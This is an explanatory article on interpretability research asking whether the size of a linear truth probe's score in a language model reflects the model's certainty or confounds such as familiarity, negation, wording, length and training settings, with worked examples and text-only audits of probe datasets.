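# Does distance along a truth direction measure a language model's certainty, or familiarity, salience and wording?

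## What a truth probe's score is and why it is read as confidence

A truth probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. Language models often state falsehoods confidently, so researchers developed truth probes in the early 2020s in the hope of reading what a model holds true from its internal state, without trusting its answers. The probe gives each statement a score, whose sign classifies the statement as true or false. Many readers take the size of the score as a measure of how sure the model is.

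That second step needs its own evidence, because the size of the score may follow something other than certainty that lies along the same direction. Certainty here means how strongly the model holds a statement true or false, as shown by evidence other than the probe. A true statement about Paris may score higher than a true statement about a small Moroccan town because the model is more certain of it, because "Paris" is a common word in the training text, or because the sentences differ in length.

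### From a statement to an activation

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

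In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the activation at "The" contains nothing about "France", which comes later, while an activation at the end of the sentence can draw on the whole sentence. Researchers therefore usually probe the last token, often the full stop.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which activations affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and measured how strongly the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". Then they reran the prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from a prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations changed the answer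 in three places: over the city's name, over the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They looked for a representation of truth in the second of these places.

### From an activation to a probability

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If the activations for a dataset's true and false statements form two separate clouds, a direction from the false cloud to the true one is a truth direction.

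Marks and Tegmark found theirs by subtraction. They averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false statements, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

They also centred the data, subtracting the overall mean from every activation so that the boundary between true and false passes through zero. The projection score of a centred activation x is then the dot product θ · x, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A positive score falls on the true side and a negative one on the false side. The projection magnitude is the score's distance from zero. To turn the score z into something that looks like a probability, they applied the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive scores to nearly 1 and large negative scores to nearly 0.

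A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the true statements in a balanced training set average (4, 3) and the false ones average (2, 2). The truth direction is then (2, 1) and the overall mean is (3, 2.5).

| Statement | Activation | After centring | Score | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | (4.5, 3.5) | (1.5, 1) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 | 0.98 |
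| "Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco." | (3.5, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "The city of Chicago is in Canada." | (2, 1.5) | (−1, −1) | 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3 | 0.05 |

The probe gets all three right. It is natural to add that the model is 98% sure about Paris and only 82% sure about Tiztoutine, and this addition is the claim at issue. (Dividing each score by the length of the direction, here √5 or about 2.24, gives the geometric distance to the boundary, without changing the order.)

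The other common way to find a direction is logistic regression, which uses the same formula, σ(w · x), but sets w by training. Poulis and colleagues, for example, adjusted w over 1,000 steps so that the probe gave high probabilities to statements labelled true and low ones to statements labelled false.

The two methods can give different directions. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two clouds, whereas logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the training examples. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a second feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. The direction found by logistic regression tilts to reduce the interference, and so no longer matches the truth direction. This tilt may hardly change which statements are labelled true or false. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026),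 which studies whether a model's activations reveal that an answer is correct, logistic regression and a classifier based on the distance to each class's mean ranked answers almost equally well (0.773 and 0.771 on the AUROC measure explained below). Two methods that rank answers about equally well can still give the same statement scores of different sizes.

### Why the score looks like a degree of belief

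A truth probe's score is read as confidence partly because of the form it takes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the activations of true and false sentences and described its output as the probability that a statement is truthful. Levinstein and Herrmann, who rebuilt and criticised that probe, still describe its output as a number "intended to be thought of as a subjective probability". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, are the most explicit. They say that projecting an activation onto a truth direction gives an output that one can interpret as the model's "degree of belief" in the sentence.

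Distance is also read as confidence because classifiers tend to make their mistakes near the boundary, so distance from it often predicts errors. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, show this for emotions. They asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and fitted a linear boundary between the activations for each pair of emotions. In held-out data, comments that the model had misclassified lay closer to the boundary than comments it had classified correctly. Choi and Weber then used the distances as a measure of the model's confidence and could predict fairly well which answers were right. They converted the distances into probabilities by fitting a second set of regressions on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, rather than reading probabilities directly from the distances. Their result also concerns emotion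 categories, not the truth of statements.

The strongest support for reading the score as confidence comes from intervention experiments. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then checked whether the model's answer changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the altered false statements "TRUE" with as much confidence as it does real true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. The logistic-regression direction from the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. So at least some truth directions affect what a model outputs. But these figures are averages over many statements and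 compare the true side with the false side, so they don't show whether the model is more confident in a statement that scores 4 than in one that scores 1.5.

Researchers do compare the sizes of these scores. *Social Priors* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to accept one of four descriptions of a world. It projects claims from each world onto a truth direction and subtracts the average score for the other three worlds from the average for the model's own. The evidence that the direction still works in the fine-tuned models is that it separated 200 held-out true and false statements with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00, a measure that depends on the order of the scores and not their size.

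### What accuracy and AUROC leave untested

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the boundary. For a truth probe, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

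If we add a false statement with a score of 2 to the worked example, the probe wrongly classifies it as true. The two true statements (4 and 1.5) and two false ones (−3 and 2) make four true-false pairs. The true statement scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, and accuracy is also 0.75. Doubling the truth direction to (4, 2) doubles every score but leaves both measures unchanged. The sigmoid, however, rises from 0.82 to 0.95 for the Tiztoutine statement and from 0.88 to 0.98 for the misclassified one.

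Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that when a score is used to choose which answers to review, any transformation that preserves the score's order selects the same answers. The size of the score therefore hardly matters for review, but it matters a great deal for a claim about certainty. Raw sizes also have no common unit across probes, so Schouten and colleagues had to rescale their probes' scores to equal variance before they could compare them.

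Calibration comes closer to testing what the numbers mean. A probe is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a probability of about 0.8, about 80% are true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by probability, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of statements that are true. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, and zero is a perfect score.

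In practice, a method can rank well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe on a forecasting model with the confidence the model states in words. The two had nearly the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758, but the calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 came true 70% of the time. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting fabricated content, the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of only 0.527, barely better than guessing. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained to predict correct answers to trivia questions still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

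Even good calibration would not show that a probe measures the model's certainty, because calibration compares the probe's scores with what is true, not with how certain the model is. A second fit on labelled data, like Choi and Weber's, can turn almost any useful score into decent probabilities, including one based on how common a name is. Gulati and Wunder note a similar ambiguity in their own probe, which predicts whether a model's answer is correct. The model's judgment of an answer usually agrees with the answer's correctness, so training on correctness labels cannot show which of the two the probe detects.

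Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set stricter conditions for calling an internal quantity a degree of belief. It should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which grades forecasts so that forecasters expect to score best by reporting their real probabilities. It should also roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. They suggest including test claims that no model could reasonably hold firm beliefs about, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A large score on that claim would be hard to explain as certainty.

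### The rival explanations

"The city of Paris is in France" is short, affirmative and about a famous place. Each statement below is also true, but differs from that sentence, or from a close paraphrase of it, in a way that could change the score.

| Rival explanation | Example | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | "Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco." | The model has probably seen the name only rarely |
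| Salience | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four." | The word "eighty" may stand out more than the comparison |
| Negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | The word "not" makes a mismatched pair of names true |
| Wording | "Two is smaller than seven." | "Seven is larger than two" makes the same claim |
| Length | "Paris is a city in France, Dortmund is a city in Germany and Athens is a city in Greece." | Many more tokens come before the full stop |
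| Prompt format | "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:" | The last token is now a colon, after a question |

Familiarity is how much exposure a model had to an entity or claim in training, which researchers usually have to estimate from page views, word counts or token probabilities. Salience is the share of the variation among a set of activations that a feature accounts for. In Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-7B, for example, number comparisons clustered by surface details such as the presence of "eighty". The last four rows all concern a statement's surface form rather than what it claims. Length is easy to overlook. Poulis and colleagues made their statements harder by adding facts and operations, which also made them longer, and they say they cannot rule out that length affected their results.

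None of these explanations excludes certainty, and familiarity is the hardest to separate from it. A model that has seen thousands of sentences about Paris and a handful about Tiztoutine may well be more certain about Paris, for good reason, so we would expect familiarity to correlate with the score whether the score measures certainty or familiarity. A rival factor could move true and false statements the same way along the direction (an additive shift) or push both further from the boundary in proportion to their distance from it (multiplicative scaling), and only multiplicative scaling looks like a general gain in confidence.

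## Theory: why correct classification leaves the size of the score open

A truth probe labels a statement correctly whenever the statement's score is on the right side of zero. The score can therefore change by any amount without affecting accuracy, as long as it doesn't cross zero. A little algebra shows what could cause such changes and why better training or recalibration does not necessarily remove them.

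### A score as a sum of contributions

Much interpretability research on language models assumes that an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction. Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) identifies two parts of this assumption, that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. If certainty is the intensity of a truth feature, then a longer component along the truth direction means the model is more certain.

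The trouble is that a probe measures the whole activation. Write a centred activation as

x = c·t + f·u + r

Here t is the truth direction and c is the model's certainty, positive for statements it holds true and negative for those it holds false. The vector u is a direction for familiarity, f is how familiar the entity is, and r is everything else. The score along a probe direction w is then

w · x = c(w · t) + f(w · u) + w · r

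The score varies with certainty alone only if the other terms are constant. The familiarity term is constant if w is perpendicular to u, or if all the statements are equally familiar. It can still vary when familiarity is uncorrelated with the labels, because true and false statements are then equally familiar only on average.

Suppose certainty adds 1.5 to the score of every true statement and subtracts 1.5 from the score of every false one, and familiarity adds 1 for statements about famous places and subtracts 1 for statements about obscure ones.

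| Statement | Certainty | Familiarity | Score | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | +1.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| "Tiztoutine is in Morocco." | +1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "Paris is in Japan." | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "Tiztoutine is in Peru." | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

Accuracy is 100% and the AUROC is 1. The example assumes that the model is equally certain about all four statements, yet the probabilities make it look nearly sure about Paris and France and seriously doubtful about Tiztoutine and Morocco. The labels stay correct as long as familiarity adds or subtracts less than 1.5. At 1.4, the two true statements would get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.52, and accuracy would still be perfect.

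Ordinary training can produce a probe that gives these scores. Suppose the truth direction is (1, 0) and the familiarity direction is (1, 1), so the two are not perpendicular. The four activations are then (2.5, 1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−2.5, −1). Familiarity cancels in the average of the true statements and in the average of the false ones, so the difference of means, (3, 0), points exactly along the truth direction. But familiarity still affects each statement's score along (1, 0), and these scores are the ones in the table. The direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to familiarity, gives the correct scores of 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5.

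This tilt is an advantage for reading certainty from single statements, although Marks and Tegmark describe it as a weakness of logistic regression because it loses the truth direction. The direction that works best for changing a model's answers may therefore be a poor one for measuring how sure the model is. Marks and Tegmark use two formulas. They score new kinds of statement along the plain difference of means, θ · x. For held-out statements of the same kind as the training data, they use θ · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This correction tilts the boundary to allow for interfering features.

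Either remedy works only if the training data vary in familiarity. A difference-of-means probe trained only on the two Paris statements would have its centre at (1, 1). The true statement about Tiztoutine would then score −0.5 along (1, 0), and the probe would classify it as false.

### Replacement, shift and scaling

A confound is a factor other than certainty that affects the score. It can replace the truth direction, shift the score, or scale the score's distance from the boundary.

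Replacement happens when the training labels correlate with some other feature and the probe follows that feature instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark deliberately produced this effect by training probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, so the probes could learn only how probable the text was. These probes classified Spanish–English translations accurately because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. Poulis and colleagues suspect that probes on early layers may likewise follow surface features, such as whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Methods that use no labels, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), are even less constrained to follow truth. Replacement is at least easy to detect, because accuracy drops sharply on data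 where the other feature no longer matches truth.

Shifting or scaling the scores can leave accuracy unchanged. The familiarity effect in the worked example is a shift. It would be scaling if familiarity instead multiplied the certainty contribution of 1.5 by 5/3 for famous places and by 1/3 for obscure ones.

| Statement | Score with a shift | Score with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | 2.5 | 2.5 |
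| "Tiztoutine is in Morocco." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Paris is in Japan." | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "Tiztoutine is in Peru." | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The true statements have the same scores in both columns, so finding that truths about famous places score higher than truths about obscure ones does not show which effect is at work. An experimenter also needs scores for false statements about the same places. The midpoint between a place's true and false scores gives the shift, and half the gap between them gives the scaled distance. In the shift column, the midpoints are +1 for Paris and −1 for Tiztoutine, and both half-gaps are 1.5. In the scaling column, both midpoints are 0, and the half-gaps are 2.5 for Paris and 0.5 for Tiztoutine.

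If we read the score as certainty, a shift is an error, because it raises the scores of all claims about Paris, including claims that contradict each other. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" get probabilities of 0.92 and 0.38, which add up to 1.30. At most one of the two can be true, so coherent probabilities would add up to no more than 1.

Scaling does not break any such rule. The model may be surer about Paris, in which case the wider gap is correct. Or the activations for common names may spread out more, with no difference in certainty. Both explanations predict the same scores. To choose between them, we need evidence from outside the probe, such as whether the model gets more questions about obscure places wrong or changes its answers about them more easily.

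*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a result with several possible explanations. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the main direction of the differences between their activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Along this axis, the AUROC was 0.938 for 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce. It was 0.792 for 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, where the model completed only 64 of 200 sampled prompts correctly. The lower AUROC could come from narrower gaps between true and false sentences when the model does not know the fact, from greater scatter in the scores, or from a shift that differs from subject to subject. Such a shift cancels when the axis is fitted to differences within pairs, but it remains when each sentence is scored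 separately. The two sets also contain different kinds of facts, which affects how well a single axis separates true from false. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC of the single axis fell to 0.638, while a logistic probe on the full activations still reached 0.841.

### The length of the activation

There is another way to write the score, which shows a confound that has nothing to do with any particular feature. For an activation h before centring,

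w · h = |w| |h| cos(angle)

where |w| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and the angle is the one between them. If one activation points the same way as another but is twice as long, its score is twice as large.

This matters because most modern language models largely ignore that length. They rescale an activation to a standard length before each processing step, so the step depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its original length (Naihin and Stambler, 2026, *Size Doesn't Matter*). In one of the paper's tests, exchanging the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging their lengths.

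Naihin and Stambler studied sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features. The usual kind scores a feature with the same product as a truth probe. They instead multiplied the cosine by the activation's length, |h|, raised to a power learned in training, where 0 means that only direction counts and 1 gives the ordinary product. The learned power was about 0.26. Their eight test tasks did not include truth. Sentiment was an exception among the tasks because the ordinary product detected it better, so length may carry useful information about some features.

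Centring changes the identity but does not remove length from it. With m as the mean activation,

w · (h − m) = |w| |h| cos(angle) − w · m

so centring subtracts the same number from every score. The previous section's example had w = (2, 1) and m = (3, 2.5), which makes that number 8.5. The table below makes each of its three activations 10% longer without changing its direction.

| Statement | Score before centring | Centred score | Centred score if 10% longer |
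|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | 12.5 | 4 | 5.25 |
| "Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco." | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "The city of Chicago is in Canada." | 5.5 | −3 | −2.45 |

All three statements, including the false one, move towards "true". If the mean activation projected to zero on the probe direction, extra length would simply scale the scores. Extra length acts more like a shift when the mean lies far along that direction, as it does here.

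One could score an activation by only its cosine with the truth direction. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses cosines to score its features, so that the scales of different methods are comparable. But a cosine falls whenever an unrelated feature makes the activation longer. An activation with a truth component of 3 and nothing else has a cosine of 1 with the truth direction. Adding a perpendicular component of 4, such as one for topic, lowers the cosine to 0.6 without changing the truth component.

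### Where the scale of the weights comes from

The length of w also multiplies every score, and it depends on how the probe was made. With the difference of means, doubling every activation also doubles θ, so the scores become four times as large. A statement that scored 1.5 would score 6, and its probability would rise from 0.82 to 0.998. Marks and Tegmark's covariance correction removes this dependence on units. If the activations for true and false statements are each normally distributed with the same covariance, and the dataset is balanced, the corrected score equals the log-odds that a statement is true, which is the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. These probabilities concern the labels in the dataset, not the model's certainty.

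Logistic regression has a stranger problem. When some direction separates the training statements perfectly, making w longer always improves the fit, because it pushes the probabilities of true statements closer to 1 and those of false statements closer to 0. No finite w is best. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove what gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, does in this situation. After t steps the weights are

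w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The direction of the weights therefore converges, but their length grows without limit, and so does the size of every training score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, restates the theorem and concludes that only the limiting direction is meaningful. Ignoring the remainder, the weights are twice as long after a million steps as after a thousand, which doubles every score without changing any labels.

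Perfect separation is common in this setting. Marks and Tegmark's dataset of negated Spanish–English translations has 354 statements. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost certainly separate 354 points even if the labels are random.

In practice, researchers stop training early or add regularisation, a penalty on the length of the weight vector w, and this choice sets the scale of the score. The next table shows the results of fitting logistic regression to the four activations of the worked example, with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w added to the average loss.

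| λ | Probability for "Paris is in France" | Probability for "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" | Ratio of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 1.3 |

All three probes classify every statement correctly. The model and its certainty are the same in each row, and only a training setting differs. The penalty also changes the direction of w. A strong penalty moves w towards the difference of means, where the ratio of the scores is 5, and a weak one lets w move towards the tilted direction, where the ratio is 1. So a researcher who changes λ changes both how confident the model seems overall and how much more confident it seems about famous places.

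### Recalibration with a single curve

The usual remedy for an arbitrary scale is to recalibrate. Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, to a trained probe's scores z on labelled data so that σ(Az + B) matches the share of statements that are true. A corrects a scale that is too large or too small for all statements alike, and B corrects a misplaced boundary. More flexible methods replace the sigmoid with any curve that rises with the score.

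None of these methods can separate two statements that have the same score. Suppose that certainty, in log-odds, matches how often the statements are true, and that familiarity again adds or subtracts 1. A statement about a famous place with a certainty of 0.5 and one about an obscure place with a certainty of 2.5 then both score 1.5, although the correct probabilities are 0.62 for the first and 0.92 for the second. If the two kinds are equally common at this score, the best curve gives both the average, 0.77, which is 0.15 too high for the famous places and 0.15 too low for the obscure ones. An ordinary calibration test would not detect these errors, because it pools all the statements, and over the whole dataset the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

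A rising curve also keeps the order of the scores, so it can bring the true statement about Tiztoutine level with the one about Paris only by removing the differences between all statements that score between them. Platt scaling would do roughly this to the four-statement example. Because the scores separate the labels perfectly, A would grow without limit, and both true statements would end up near 1. This would remove the distortion, but also any real differences in certainty.

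Correcting a shift requires a second input. If we can measure familiarity, f, then σ(Az + Bf + C) can subtract its contribution. Correcting for scaling may require a different slope for each group. If the model's judgments about obscure places are as accurate as those about famous ones, the obscure group needs a steeper curve. If they are less accurate, the smaller scores may already be about right, and a steeper curve would make them overconfident. The researcher has to know which factor to measure, and a well-fitting overall curve does not show which one it is.

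### What theories of training imply for magnitude

So far we have assumed that the direction t exists. Two lines of theory try to explain why such directions exist, and they lead to different expectations about the size of the score.

The better case for reading size as certainty comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate text, and that a model learns to predict the next token well. Under further conditions, they prove that the activation from which the model makes its prediction is approximately

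A[log p(c | x)] + b

Here x is the text so far, c stands for the possible combinations of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant vector. If truth is one of the concepts, a suitable linear probe can recover the log-probabilities of "true" and "false" for two texts that differ only in truth. The difference between these log-probabilities is the log-odds, and its size would be the model's certainty.

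The approximation holds when the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, but a measure of certainty is most useful where there is doubt. Near certainty, small differences in probability also produce large differences in log-odds, which double from 4.6 to 9.2 as the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. The main test on real language models does not cover the size of the score. Liu and colleagues took pairs of texts for 27 two-valued concepts and checked that each concept's direction matched its own classifier and not the others, but they normalised the vectors before comparing them to remove the effect of scale.

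*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, writes the activation as a mixture of the log-probabilities of many separate concepts. This is the sum from the start of this section, with a probability attached to each term. The paper calls recovering the separate terms ill-posed, because many decompositions produce the same activation, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. So even if the activation contains the log-odds of truth, a probe's score may mix them with the log-odds of something else.

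Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from a different idea, that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Detecting one falsehood can therefore help a model predict the next words. They trained one-layer models on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In each sequence, either both attributes were correct for their subjects or both were random.

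In the simplified version that they analyse mathematically, the model stores which attribute belongs to which subject. When the stated attribute matches the stored one, parts of the activation cancel, so the vector is shorter than when they don't match. The model then divides the vector by its length, so a component that was the same in every sequence comes out larger after a true pair than after a false one. A probe along that component gives 1 divided by the original length. This normalisation turns a difference in length into a difference in direction, and without it no linear probe can separate true from false in this model.

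In the symmetric case of the proof, the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a true pair and

1/√(2 + 2α² + 2β²)

for a false one, where α and β measure how strongly the model has stored the association. With α = β = 1 the false score is 0.41, and with α = β = 2 it is 0.24. Stronger storage widens the gap, but all the movement is on the false side. If familiar facts have stronger associations (an inference, since every fact in the toy model has the same strength), then falsehoods about famous places should score further from the boundary than falsehoods about obscure places, while truths about both should score the same. That is neither a pure shift nor even scaling. In this model, moreover, β also governs how strongly the model predicts the right attribute after a true pair, so familiarity and certainty would be partly the same quantity.

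Large models may work differently. Ravfogel and colleagues studied versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved during training. They used a probe to detect whether the preceding statements were true. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.83 as the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% to 88%. But they found no evidence that normalisation produced the separation between true and false, which built up gradually over many layers.

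## Audits of the text alone: what wording and length already predict

A probe trained on labels can follow some other feature instead of truth only if that feature correlates with the labels. Researchers can check for such a correlation without running a language model. They train an ordinary classifier on the statements' words, or on simple counts such as the number of words, and measure how often it predicts the labels correctly. The classifier learns only from the training statements, which don't reveal where an unseen city lies. If it still labels statements about such cities accurately, their wording or length predicts the labels, and a probe with the same accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents truth.

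### Accuracy from wording, and the headroom above it

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran this audit on the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used to study truth directions. Garg described each statement by its n-grams (runs of one or two words and of two to four characters), giving more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. For each dataset, Garg tried linear and nonlinear classifiers, picked the best one using part of the training data, and scored it on separate test statements. Garg calls this accuracy the floor. Chance is about 0.50 on every dataset.

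| Dataset | Statements about | Accuracy from wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than | Which number is larger | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| smaller_than | Which number is smaller | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| sp_en_trans | Spanish–English translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| common_claim_true_false | Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| companies_true_false | Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| cities | Which country a city is in | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
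| neg_cities | The same, with "not" | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |

The number comparisons are predictable because their words are enough to work out the answer. Suppose a linear classifier gives "ninety", "eighty" and "fifty" weights of 9, 8 and 5, and gives the word pairs "than eighty" and "than fifty" weights of −16 and −10. "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" then scores 8 + 5 − 10 = 3, and "Fifty-four is larger than eighty-one" scores 5 + 8 − 16 = −3. "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-four" scores 4, because the size of the score is the difference between the tens digits. A probe that had found a similar rule would give scores further from zero for wide gaps than for narrow ones, which would look like greater confidence.

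To put a probe's accuracy in context, Garg calculates how much of the headroom it recovers, where the headroom is the distance from the floor to the best possible score:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling here is 1, so a floor of 0.65 leaves headroom of 0.35. A probe that is right 95% of the time recovers 0.30 of that, or 86%. On larger_than the headroom is only 0.01, so even a perfect probe would barely beat a prediction from the words alone. This doesn't prove that the probe relies on the words, because a model that compares the numbers correctly would give the same labels. Like accuracy, the share of headroom recovered does not depend on the size of the scores.

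### Transfer between datasets

A harder test is to train on one dataset and score on another with different wording. Garg ran the text classifier on four of the transfer tests that Marks and Tegmark published for their difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than and smaller_than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
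| cities and neg_cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | neg_cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows are good evidence for truth directions. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, yet the probes recover 94% of the headroom. By contrast, Garg found that wording alone could explain most of the accuracy of published probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Those probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and a text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations.

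The text classifier's accuracy of 0.00 in the bottom row means it got every statement wrong, which takes a rule as consistent as one that gets them all right. With the invented weights above, "Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four" still scores 3, although it is false. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 shows nearly the same reversal, so its direction probably followed something like "the first number is larger" rather than truth. The 70B probe was close to chance.

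The 0.35 for cities arose because the text classifier had memorised some of the city–country pairs, and the neg_cities dataset repeats every pair with "not" added and the label reversed. The 70B probe's similar 0.37 may have a different cause, because negation can also change how a model represents truth.

### Negation and hedging in TruthfulQA

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used far less information than Garg. Their data was TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They reduced each answer to six numbers, called SURFACE6: the count of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedges such as "probably", the word count, the average word length and the variety of vocabulary. A logistic regression on these numbers, without the questions, separated correct from incorrect answers with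 an AUROC of 0.715.

Negation contributed most to the prediction. Removing the negation count lowered the AUROC to 0.641, and removing both negation features lowered it to 0.592, whereas removing the word count lowered it only to 0.709. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. This is partly because the questions are about misconceptions, and the true answer to such a question is often a denial. But a probe trained on these answers could learn to detect denials.

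To remove the pattern, Namjoo and colleagues deleted the answer pairs that contributed most to it. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the pairs.
2. For each pair, measure how far the correct answer differs from the incorrect one on each feature, in standard deviations.
3. Keep only the differences that run the same way as the average difference in the dataset, multiply the size of each by the size of the classifier's weight for that feature, and add up the results.
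4. Delete the pair with the highest total, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC above the limit.

Suppose a correct answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than its incorrect partner, and the negation weight is 0.8. The negation difference adds 1.2 to the pair's total. If the correct answer is also shorter, while correct answers in the dataset tend to be longer, the length difference adds nothing.

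The pruning procedure kept 476 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528, while random subsets of the same size stayed at 0.715. Pruning also changed the mix of topics, keeping 14 of the 16 pairs about misquotations but only 3 of the 16 about nutrition.

Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether classifiers trained on activations pick up the same cues. They collected 131 new pairs in which the false answer opens with a negation, contains a hedge and is longer, while the true answer is a short positive statement. A linear classifier on Llama-3.2-3B's activations, trained on all of TruthfulQA, chose the true answer in only 27% of these pairs. The same classifier trained on the pruned set chose it in 45%, still below chance. On naturally written answers, the first scored 63% and the second 61%. Pruning helped most of the nine models tested, but Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, fell from 59% to 57% on the new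 pairs.

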